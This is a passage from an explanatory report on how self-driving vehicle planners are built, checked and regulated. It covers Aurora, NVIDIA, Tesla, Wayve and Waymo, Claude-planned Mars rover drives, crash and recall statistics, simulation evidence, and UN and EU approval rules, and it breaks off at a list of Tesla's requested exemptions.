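*AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024) describes how Aurora's system generates many possible trajectories, ranks them, starts to follow the best one and repeats the process many times a second. Aurora puts written requirements into both the proposer, which generates the trajectories, and the ranker. The proposer offers only trajectories that a truck can physically drive. The ranker applies rules that must always hold, which Aurora calls invariants, such as stopping at red lights and staying on the roadway. It also prevents the truck from avoiding one collision by causing another.

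The rest of the ranking comes from expert drivers. Aurora learns a reward for each trajectory using a maximum-entropy model, which in its standard form converts rewards into probabilities:

    probability of a trajectory = e^(its reward) / sum of e^(reward) over all proposals

Suppose a truck could stay in its lane, change lanes now, or brake and merge later, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the expert changed lanes, training raises the reward for changing lanes relative to the other options. If that reward rose to 3 and the others stayed the same, the probability of changing lanes would be about 71%, and the truck would choose it. When experts have never faced a situation, or might handle it badly, Aurora's staff can label simulated scenes instead.

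Written rules are most useful in rare situations, such as meeting a vehicle going the wrong way on an interstate, because there is little data to learn from. They can only refer to things the system represents in a readable form. Bagnell notes that engineers can write a rule such as "don't depart the roadway" only if the software has a meaningful representation of the roadway.

An assessor can trace the red-light rule to a requirement and test it, but cannot do the same for the learned preference between two lawful lane changes. The rule also works only if perception detects the light. A written rule inside the ranker is still part of the planner, so it is not the kind of independent checker that ISO 26262 decomposition requires.

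Aurora published its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* shortly before it planned to start driverless operations between Dallas and Houston. The company had separate safety cases for trucks with and without an operator on board, because the driverless case cannot use an operator's training and ability to take over as evidence. In driverless operation, a fault management system responds to failures, and the truck can pull over if, for example, cleaning does not restore a dirty sensor. Remote specialists can review situations that the truck flags.

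Waabi, another self-driving truck company, also rejects both fully hand-written planners and opaque learned ones. Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, told Observer in *How Waabi’s Raquel Urtasun Is Building One A.I. Brain to Drive Trucks* (2026) that people cannot write enough rules to cover everything, and she criticised networks that output an action without explicit reasoning. Waabi's trucks still had safety drivers in September 2026.

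### Two driving stacks in a Mercedes-Benz

NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses an end-to-end model for the core driving and runs a classical stack in parallel as a guardrail. The classical stack has its own perception and planning, so it can produce a trajectory as well as check one.

According to *NVIDIA's L2++ to L4 strategy*, a post from the software company Spyrosoft, both of the car's stacks propose trajectories at the same time, and an arbiter selects the safer and more comfortable one. A mathematical rule called the Safety Force Field sets an outer limit on what the car may do.

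"Safer and more comfortable" doesn't settle cases where one plan is safer and the other is more comfortable. At the stopped van, the classical stack might propose waiting while the end-to-end model proposes a smooth pass with slightly more risk. The choice depends on how the arbiter weighs safety against comfort, so the arbiter needs as much scrutiny as either planner. Without its verifier, Mosaic had more at-fault collisions than either of its planners had alone, so adding a second planner is not enough to make a system safer. If NVIDIA's design works similarly, much of the safety argument has to rest on the outer limit.

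*NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* (Kani) reports that TÜV Rheinland assessed the driving software against UN safety requirements for complex electronic systems, and that NVIDIA's operating system meets level D of ISO 26262. Neither means that the end-to-end network itself meets level D. The article also lists a Euro NCAP award for the CLA, but Euro NCAP rates crash protection and features such as emergency braking, not whether a car can drive itself across a city.

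The CLA's system is driver assistance, so the driver must supervise it. NVIDIA markets it as "Level 2++", which is not an SAE level. NVIDIA describes the new S-Class as ready for Level 4 and intends it for future robotaxi services through Uber. *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* (Potter, October 2026) reported that Mercedes-Benz was extending its work with NVIDIA towards Levels 3 and 4, but that none of the European projects was yet a full commercial service.

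NVIDIA has also changed how it presents the design. Its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pairs the Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks", which could mean a complete second planner or something much smaller.

### The case for one network at Tesla and Wayve

Tesla replaced its hand-written planner with a single network that takes in camera video and other data and outputs steering and acceleration. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, says the main reason is that "codifying human values is really difficult". His example is a large puddle on a two-way road. A written cost function needs one penalty for driving through the puddle and another for entering the oncoming lane, and the second should change with visibility and traffic. People looking at the scene can easily tell that the other lane is empty and that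 they should go around.

He also gives an engineering reason. Conventional code takes different branches in different scenes, so its computing time varies, while a single network has a predictable delay. This is a fair criticism of planners that search or optimise until they find a solution, but PDM-Closed avoids much of the problem by always simulating fifteen proposals.

In his best example, a car ahead loses control on a slippery highway and spins out of the Tesla's path towards a barrier. The Tesla begins braking before the car hits the barrier and bounces back. A planner that forecasts constant speed and direction, as PDM-Closed does, would have predicted that the car would keep moving out of the way. The video shows what Tesla hopes to gain from learning, though one video cannot show how often the network gets this right.

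According to Teslarati, Elluswamy has also written that robots trained on human data learn values aligned with those of humans. Urmson's stop-sign example is an objection to this, because human data includes habits that the law forbids. Urmson expects developers of pure end-to-end systems to play "whack-a-mole" with bad behaviour. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, uses the same term for his opponents' problem and argues that a single large model avoids it, because developers can train the model on all the difficult cases at once. Neither gives figures on how often a fix breaks something else, which would be needed to settle the disagreement.

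Tesla's cars have two computers with separate power supplies and sensor inputs. Each runs a copy of the networks, and the copies cross-check each other. If one computer fails, the other can drive. This protects against hardware faults, but the cross-check will probably miss a mistake that both copies have learned. An independently developed checker might catch it.

Elluswamy also points to the network's extra outputs, which can include detected vehicles, road boundaries, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene and plain-language answers. Developers use these to investigate errors. If the car parks too close to another, they can check whether the reconstruction misplaced the other car. He says this allows guarantees about rare situations, which claims too much. In his earlier talk, he called these outputs "auxiliary" and said only the control actions ultimately matter in the car.

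In June 2026, Elluswamy reported that Tesla had shipped its self-driving software to 1.3 million vehicles, including some in Europe, and was operating robotaxis without supervision in Austin, Houston and Dallas. Customers have to supervise their own cars, so an attentive driver can catch errors that both of the car's computers miss. A robotaxi with nobody inside does not have this protection.

Wayve, a British company, has also built its system around a single model. It sells the software to carmakers such as Nissan, and Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* compares the product to Tesla's. Wayve's architecture diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI found no details of how it works. Wayve has separately described training an "emergency reflex" in simulation and possibly giving it extra sensor data. A trained reflex may well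 prevent crashes, but it would count as a checker only if it could reject the main model's output and was somewhat independent of that model.

Understanding AI concludes that Waymo, Tesla and Wayve differ less than their marketing suggests. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo makes the related point that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a system, and that a system trained this way can still have separate modules. Both points hold for the learned parts, but whether a separate component can reject a trajectory matters a great deal for a safety case. Waymo has disclosed much more about such a component than Tesla or Wayve has.

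### Checking a rover's route before it drives

Engineers have more time to check plans for a Mars rover. A signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive, so they cannot steer the rover live. Human planners normally mark out a route as a series of waypoints and send it in advance. Nobody can retrieve a stuck rover, and Spirit never got out of the sand trap it drove into in 2009.

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover followed routes planned by Anthropic's AI model Claude. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the model used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then plotted a path with waypoints. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

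Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how engineers first gave Claude information from years of rover driving. Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers then ran the plan through their usual drive simulation, which models more than 500,000 variables, to predict the rover's positions and find hazards.

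People also reviewed the route and made small changes before sending it, although NASA's announcement describes the AI as creating a route "without the input of human route planners". The rover's drivers divided one part of the route more finely because ground-level images, which Claude had not received, showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly. During the drive, the rover's AutoNav system could steer around obstacles between waypoints.

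The engineers could use a general-purpose model without explaining its weights because they checked each plan before the rover carried it out. Two drives are too few to show how often such plans would fail. A car in traffic has a fraction of a second for the same check. Rovers and many warehouse robots can wait safely while people think, but a car on a motorway cannot.

### Who proposes, checks and overrides

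| System | Proposes the movement | Checks it | Can override it | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxi | Learned world decoder | Separate validation layer, described as AI-based | Validation layer | No driver in the car |
| Aurora truck, driverless | Proposer limited to drivable trajectories | Ranker with written invariants and learned rewards | Invariants in the ranker; fault management after a failure | No operator on board; remote specialists can assist |
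| Mercedes-Benz CLA | End-to-end model and classical stack | Arbiter and Safety Force Field | Safety Force Field; driver | Driver at all times |
| Tesla, customer's car | Single network | Copy of the network on a second computer | Driver; second computer after a hardware failure | Driver at all times |
| Tesla robotaxi, unsupervised | Single network | Copy of the network on a second computer | Second computer after a hardware failure | Nobody in the car |
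| Wayve, driver assistance | Single network | "Safety expert" subsystem, function undisclosed | Driver | Driver at all times |
| Perseverance, December 2025 | Claude for waypoints; AutoNav between them | Simulation and human rover drivers | Rover drivers before transmission; AutoNav near obstacles | People review the plan but cannot intervene live |

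## Evidence from miles driven and simulated

An assessor can measure a learned planner's crash rate by dividing its number of crashes by the distance driven, but cannot predict that rate by reading the planner's weights. Deaths are so rare that a fleet has to drive an enormous distance before an assessor can estimate the death rate with much confidence.

### The miles needed to measure rare events

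Suppose a fleet has a true rate of r deaths per mile. If deaths happen independently, the probability of driving N miles without one is

    probability of no deaths = e^(−rN)

If a fleet's death rate is r per mile, the probability that it drives N miles without a death drops to 5% when rN is about 3. A fleet that has driven N miles without a death therefore has a 95% upper bound of about 3/N on its rate, because at any higher rate, the chance of no deaths in N miles would be less than 5%.

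More than 40,000 people died on American roads in 2023, according to Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, and Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles. That is roughly 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet has a lower death rate, its operator needs about 240 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000126) without a death. If one person dies, the operator needs about 380 million miles.

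A fleet can be much safer than human drivers and still fail this test. If its true death rate is half the human rate, it will have 1.5 deaths on average in 240 million miles, and only a 22% chance of having none. Even a fleet with a tenth of the human rate has about a one in four chance of at least one death.

Testing for injury crashes takes fewer miles because they are more common. On the streets where Waymo operates, human-driven cars are involved in about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so 0.8 million miles without one would be enough. For crashes that seriously injure or kill someone, the human rate is 0.21 per million miles, so about 14 million miles would be needed. But a low injury rate does not guarantee a low death rate, because a planner might avoid thousands of minor collisions at junctions and still, very occasionally, hit a pedestrian at full speed without braking.

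### Waymo's crash record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
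| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are approximate, calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's counts but not for uncertainty in the human rate.

The human rates come from police crash records and mileage data for the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This adjustment helps Waymo, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

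Other choices are harder to assess. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and the human drivers include drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its vehicle, so the record omits any crash that a Waymo caused between two other cars. Police data also omit vehicles that weren't touched. Waymo uses the police report to judge whether a crash was serious, and marks the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time. Only three crashes were classified as serious, so three more among the unknowns would double Waymo's rate, although it would still be about 90% lower than the human rate.

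Waymo's advantage also varies with the type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, which make up nearly half of its injury crashes. These figures do not separate out crashes in which the Waymo was hit from behind.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objects that Waymo's mileage is a tiny fraction of what Americans drive in a year, according to an article on thevergetoday.pages.dev. This objection is weak for injury crashes because the precision of the comparison depends on how many crashes Waymo has had and how different the rates are, not on its share of national driving. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 people is about as precise in a large country as in a small one. The call in Streetsblog USA for more independent verification is more reasonable, since Waymo chose the methods,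 though its crash reports are public and it publishes the data needed to repeat the analysis. In the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), the newspaper's own analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling.

The objection about mileage is much stronger for deaths. At the national rate, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in about 3.4 deaths. Any fatal crashes would be among Waymo's three most serious, but Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. With no deaths, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, just under the human rate. Three deaths would be consistent with any rate from 0.2 to 3.2 per 100 million miles. The national rate is only a rough benchmark, since it includes freeways and country roads.

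The record is good evidence that cars with a learned planner can injure far fewer people than human drivers do. But it covers the whole system, including the sensors, the validation layer and remote staff, so it cannot show how much the planner contributes to the lower injury rate. It also does not compare the planner with a hand-engineered one in the same car.

### Passing stopped school buses

The campaign group Families for Safe Streets proposes in Streetsblog USA that self-driving cars should be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and never worse in any single operational design domain. Waymo's estimated rate of serious injuries is about 20 times lower than that of human drivers, though the low end of the interval is around 7 times. An average cannot show whether a fleet meets the second condition. Some of Waymo's most worrying failures have caused no crash, so they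 do not appear in its crash rates.

Manufacturers describe such failures in the recall reports they file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 Waymo vehicles that could stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. According to NHTSA, one vehicle in Atlanta drove around the front of a bus, near students getting off, and then along the other side of the bus.

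Waymo's software has features to stop its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, the software sometimes wrongly determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car moved off. The features had not caused this before the release. Police issued 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November, when the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, or roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. Most of those miles had no school bus in them, so this rate understates how often the cars failed when they met one. If they met a stopped school bus once every 100,000 miles, for example, police would have cited them in about one in twelve of those encounters.

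A written rule to stay stopped while the lights are flashing or the arm is out could have prevented these departures. An engineer could test it easily, and a runtime checker could enforce it as long as it detected the signals. Waymo's repair was similar: an update installed between 5 and 17 November prioritized staying stopped for the bus over keeping out of the way.

The rule would not have prevented the incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo stopped for a bus and queried a remote worker about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five human drivers. A rule that relies on the worker's answer fails when the answer is wrong, but a stricter rule that ignores the answer could leave the car stuck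 whenever its own detection is mistaken.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

### Driving into construction zones

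NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases in which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to the report, the software in the May events may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

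The rule "Do not enter a lane closed by cones" is easy to write, but it would help only if the software had recognised the closure and given it too low a priority, not if the software had failed to recognise it. Waymo addressed both possible causes by improving recognition and giving construction zones higher priority. It also made the car slow down when it might be in a construction zone, and changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance, which doesn't depend on the car recognising cones.

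The cars returned to freeways on 25 June, but the problem recurred. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*), but three more cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November. Two days later, California barred Waymo from its freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the state's finding of an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, it was still working on a permanent repair. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

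The crash comparison could not have given warning of this, because it covers only surface streets.

Two other recalls show more clearly what a written rule can add. On faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane it might be unable to cross. Because the car had detected the flooding, a rule to stop would have applied, but engineers would have to decide what level of certainty should make the car stop in fast traffic. The other recall followed a collision. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a Waymo had been following a police officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Engineers could write a rule that keeps the last instruction in force until the officer is visible again,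 but they would first have to anticipate that situation.

### What carries over after an update

Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software. Waymo pools the miles because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes for a useful comparison, and recent versions account for a large share of the total. But retraining can change any of a network's weights, so a retrained planner is in effect a new one, and the old miles are evidence about it only if there is reason to think it drives similarly.

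Restarting the mileage count with each release would be impractical. At two million miles a week, a new version would need about seven weeks without a serious crash to show that it has a lower rate of serious injuries than human drivers, and more than two years without a death to show that it has a lower rate of deaths. The release that caused the school bus problem went into wide use in mid-September 2025, and Waymo began replacing it in early November.

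An assessor could instead give old miles partial credit. Suppose the old version drove 200 million miles and the new one has driven 10 million. If each old mile counts as half a mile, the total is 110 million. But the crash data provide no basis for choosing a half rather than a tenth, and one fraction can't fit every behaviour. After the August 2025 release, almost all the evidence about rear-end crashes may still have applied, but the evidence about school buses did not.

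A small change to a hand-engineered planner is easier to contain. An engineer could, for example, remove the 5 m/s limit on PDM-Closed's emergency brake by editing one line. The edit changes a decision only when the car is going faster than 5 m/s and the planner predicts an imminent collision. The engineer can search recorded drives for those moments and test them, and the old evidence is still valid for drives without any. But once the car brakes, everything that follows may be different, and a lorry behind it may not stop in time.

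Engineers can also run an old and a new network on the same recordings and compare their outputs. But the outputs will probably differ slightly almost everywhere, and matching outputs on the recordings don't guarantee matching outputs in other scenes.

The school bus failure complicates this contrast because the feature that made the cars move off already existed, and what changed was the predictions it used. An unchanged rule can therefore start causing failures when a network that supplies its inputs changes. To keep old evidence about a hand-engineered planner valid, engineers also have to control changes to perception and prediction.

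Waymo evaluates every release through its safety framework and safety case, then uses the crash record to check that this process works. This treats the old miles as evidence about the process that approved the planner, which is sensible because a process that has repeatedly produced low crash rates will probably do so again. But the same process approved the August 2025 release, and the failures returned in October after Waymo had deployed the June 2026 construction-zone repair.

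### Simulation as evidence

Simulation can test a new release before it carries passengers. Waymo reports driving tens of billions of miles in simulation, enough for the 3/N rule to give a very low upper bound on the death rate. That bound applies only to the simulated world. Whether it also applies to real streets depends on which situations the simulator includes and how accurately it reproduces them.

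Suppose a set of simulated scenarios represents 99.9% of real driving, and the planner crashes there once every 10 million miles. In the remaining 0.1%, it crashes once every 1,000 miles. Its overall rate is then

    0.999 × 0.1 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.1 crashes per million miles

Over 90% of the crashes come from situations that the simulator lacks, and more simulated miles will not reveal them. Adding variations helps only within known types of scenario. For example, combining ten values each for the position and speed of a cyclist and a van produces 10,000 versions of the same street, but none includes a school bus. Engineers can estimate what is missing by checking how often new road recordings contain something that no scenario represents.

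To validate the simulator, engineers can recreate real drives, including crashes, and check whether the simulated car brakes and steers as the real one did. A tougher test is to predict how often a new release will brake hard, then compare that with the rate over its first million miles on the road. An accurate prediction would support the simulator's results on hard braking, but not on how children behave near a bus. Other road users are especially difficult to simulate accurately. On nuPlan's hard scenarios, changing the simulated traffic reversed the ranking of PDM-Closed and a learned planner.

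Simulation can provide some evidence about deaths without waiting for them to happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the test included only crashes that human drivers had, so it could not reveal a new kind of fatal crash that only a self-driving car would cause.

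Developers can also tune a planner to the test, even without meaning to. Suppose they train 20 versions that all fail 1% of the time and run each on the same 1,000 scenarios. On average, a version will fail 10, but if the failures are independent, the best will typically fail only four or five. If they release that version and report its score, it will look about twice as safe as it is. Repairing each failure and rerunning the same scenarios makes the bias worse. A separate set of scenarios that developers never see gives a less biased result, but it loses its value once they start choosing releases by it, so someone has to keep replacing it.

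Regulators could face the same problem. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that NHTSA is planning tests of "behavioral competencies" for self-driving cars, and that its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle meets the requirements. A fixed, published set of test scenes would give manufacturers that certainty, but they could train a planner to pass those scenes without making it much safer elsewhere. NHTSA could reduce this risk by publishing the requirement, such as staying stopped for a school bus, and varying the street, lighting and other traffic each time it tests a car.

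## Approval of automated vehicles for the road

An authority can judge an automated vehicle by studying its design, testing how it drives, or auditing the company that makes it. Only the first requires a planner that people can read. The rules that most large car markets agreed on in 2026 rely mainly on audits and tests, and do not prescribe any type of planner.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two sets of rules for vehicles that drive themselves, with the same technical requirements but different legal routes. Countries write Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into their own law and can use it with either type approval or self-certification. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country that cannot write it into law must notify the forum and give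 its reasons. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, and participating countries recognise each other's approvals.

Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) predicted that the rules would enter into force within about a month, which was too early for this regulation.

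Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that both sets of rules start at Level 3, so separate rules cover driver assistance.

When a manufacturer seeks approval for a robotaxi with a learned planner, auditors first examine its safety management system, the procedures it uses to find hazards, approve releases and respond to incidents. The manufacturer also submits a safety case, which might include the claim that the car passes stopped vans without endangering oncoming cyclists. It supports this claim with simulation, track tests and drives on public roads, and it has to show that the simulator is credible. Once the cars are in service, the manufacturer monitors and reports on their performance, and each car stores safety-relevant data that investigators can use after a crash.

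Very little of the approval process consists of fixed tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces the forum's minutes, in which Japan's representative says that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, likewise contrasts the draft's approach with explicitly stated performance metrics.

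This makes it harder for developers to train a network to the test, but it gives assessors a lot of discretion. Two authorities could disagree about the same safety case, and a manufacturer could then apply to the more lenient one and use its approval elsewhere. The forum has set up workshops to encourage countries to apply the rules uniformly.

### The competent and careful driver

The draft regulation's main benchmark is that the system must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Somebody has to choose the numbers that define this standard before it can be measured.

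Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² stops in about 24 metres, while one who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard needs about 35 metres. If the manufacturer models the first driver, its car must avoid this collision, but if it models the second, the collision counts as unavoidable and the car may hit the pedestrian without failing the benchmark.

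According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a July 2026 proposal for the official guidance would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept. An assessor can challenge the explanation, so the manufacturer's discretion is limited. Still, the choice of reaction time could matter more to pedestrians than whether the planner is hand-engineered or learned.

In October 2026, Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions have no matching requirement.

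Monitoring after sale is meant to catch problems that approval misses, preferably before anyone is hurt. The European Commission tested two possible warning signs on recordings containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen normal drive about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

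These are good scores, but crashes are so rare that most warnings will still be false. Suppose a measure flags 80% of dangerous stretches of driving and 20% of ordinary ones, and one stretch in 10,000 is dangerous. Then only about one flag in 2,500 marks a real danger. A regulator could use such a measure to notice that a fleet has started following other vehicles more closely after an update, but not to judge a single event.

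### What the rules have to do with AI

Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026) describes the UN's approach as technology-neutral and performance-based. During the drafting, *ADS* (2025), a paper by the parts suppliers' association CLEPA and the carmakers' association OICA, aimed to clarify a statement on the use of AI. In October 2026, Japan proposed considering whether end-to-end models need a special regime, which is the clearest sign that the rules do not contain one.

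Japan's paper lists three concerns about such models: people have little insight into how they make decisions, their behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Reproducibility is the easiest to deal with. A network with fixed weights will normally produce the same output from the same input, apart from small rounding differences, so the main obstacle is storing enough of the sensor data. Finding root causes is harder, because investigators of an end-to-end model could replay the scene and change parts of it but might never find a faulty rule like those behind the Tempe crash.

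Japan suggested identifying the issues and then discussing possible requirements for end-to-end systems before amending the text. The group responsible for the next phase has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts, which must be performance-based and technology-neutral under its mandate. A requirement that planners be readable would be difficult to reconcile with that mandate.

Approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI for safety-critical functions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, a proposal for a working group on the subject. GlobalAutoRegs also records that Britain's representative pointed out that several older UN regulations, including those on braking, steering and driver assistance, already require a functional safety assessment, but no UN framework covers AI in the systems being assessed. An assessor who receives a neural network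 under one of these regulations therefore has to decide alone how much evidence is enough.

The Netherlands has proposed filling the gap with an audited AI management system covering training data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring, so that authorities would not have to approve every model update separately. Such approvals would be slow, and manufacturers might postpone useful repairs to avoid them. Under the proposal, though, authorities would rely on the manufacturer's own process to decide which updates were safe, and Waymo used its own process to approve the release that led to the school bus failures.

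Another open question is whether a company that sells only driving software could have it approved separately. Britain has suggested approving an automated driving system as a "separate technical unit", as authorities already do with some vehicle parts. This would avoid repeating the same audit for every carmaker that buys the software. However, Britain also warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Britain would still require validation in actual vehicles, which makes sense because the stopping distance a planner must allow for depends on the vehicle's brakes.

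### Standards for software that works as designed

ISO 26262 deals mainly with malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a programming mistake. It is much less useful when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough. Three other documents are meant to cover this second case.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise from an incomplete specification, poor component performance or foreseeable misuse. The Tempe crash involved the first two, because the specification was incomplete for pedestrians away from crossings and the system repeatedly misclassified the pedestrian. The standard uses the term "triggering conditions" for circumstances that expose such weaknesses. A person pushing a bicycle across an unlit road is an example.

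The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers look for triggering conditions, estimate the risk, and then improve the system or restrict where it may operate. They test the known hazardous scenarios directly. For the unknown ones, they need evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, for instance from long drives or randomised simulation.

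Developers also need to look for triggering conditions in hand-engineered planners. PDM-Closed forecasts that a pedestrian waiting at the kerb will stay there, so a pedestrian who steps out is a triggering condition. Developers can find this weakness more easily by reading the code, but ISO 21448 does not require them to find it that way.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies similar thinking to machine learning. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish with less consensus than a full standard. Suppose engineers require a network to detect stopped vehicles at 80 metres. They have to turn this into requirements for the training and test data, such as enough vans at night, in rain and with their doors open, and check that the labels are correct. They then analyse the network's errors, decide whether other components can compensate, and argue that the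 remaining risk is acceptable. They also plan how to detect when the roads no longer resemble the data. This process provides some of the traceability that a network lacks, because an assessor can trace the 80-metre requirement to the data and tests that are supposed to satisfy it, though not to a line of code.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists the topics that a safety case for a vehicle without a human driver must address or give reasons for leaving out. It requires an independent assessment but does not prescribe a design or set a pass mark. It also ties claims to safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show a claim to be false. For the claim that a car stays stopped for school buses, the indicator could be the share of encounters in which it moves off too early. If that share exceeds its limit, the developers have to revisit the safety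 case even if nobody has been hurt.

None of these standards requires a readable planner, but an unreadable one takes more work to approve, because developers have to produce evidence about data and performance that code review could partly replace if people had written the rules.

### Limited areas and design documents in the EU

The EU had rules for fully automated vehicles before the UN did. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities approve these vehicles' automated driving systems. As adopted, it covered vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that travel between fixed points on a predefined route, and automated parking.

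Eriksson argued in November 2026 that this regulation responds to the opacity of AI by limiting where vehicles operate, testing their behaviour and monitoring them after sale. This convincingly describes how an authority can approve a system whose reasoning it can't inspect. Developers can list every junction, bus stop and difficult bend on a fixed route, so tests can cover much more of what the planner will encounter than they could for a car that drives anywhere. The limits don't help as much with other people's behaviour. A shuttle on a 5 km route can still encounter a fallen cyclist or a police officer directing traffic, and monitoring detects a failure only after it has happened on the road.

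The regulation came closest to requiring a readable design in a draft circulated by the European Commission (2021), which had entries for an outline of the software architecture and for how the manufacturer determined the system's logic. For a hand-engineered planner, the second entry could lead an assessor to a set of rules. For a learned one, a manufacturer would presumably describe the training data, the reward formula and the tests used to select the final network. An assessor would learn from this how the planner was developed, but much less about what it will do at a stopped van. Requiring documents about a design therefore does not ensure that people can inspect the design itself.

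### Tesla's argument against deterministic rules

Tesla's dispute over the European rules is the most direct test so far of whether a regulator will accept a learned planner that breaks rules written with conventional software in mind. The dispute concerns driver assistance. Under UN Regulation No. 171 (EUR-Lex version), such systems assist drivers but never replace them, so the driver remains responsible.

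Article 39 of the EU's framework law on type approval lets an authority approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules if it is at least as safe. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for its application, argues that a network trained on human driving produces the car's trajectory through "continuous probabilistic optimization", which Tesla considers incompatible with rule-based, deterministic regulations. Tesla also objects that Regulation No. 171 prevents safe and intuitive actions by restricting the system's control of the car and the conditions in which the car may act.

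The company asked for five exemptions:

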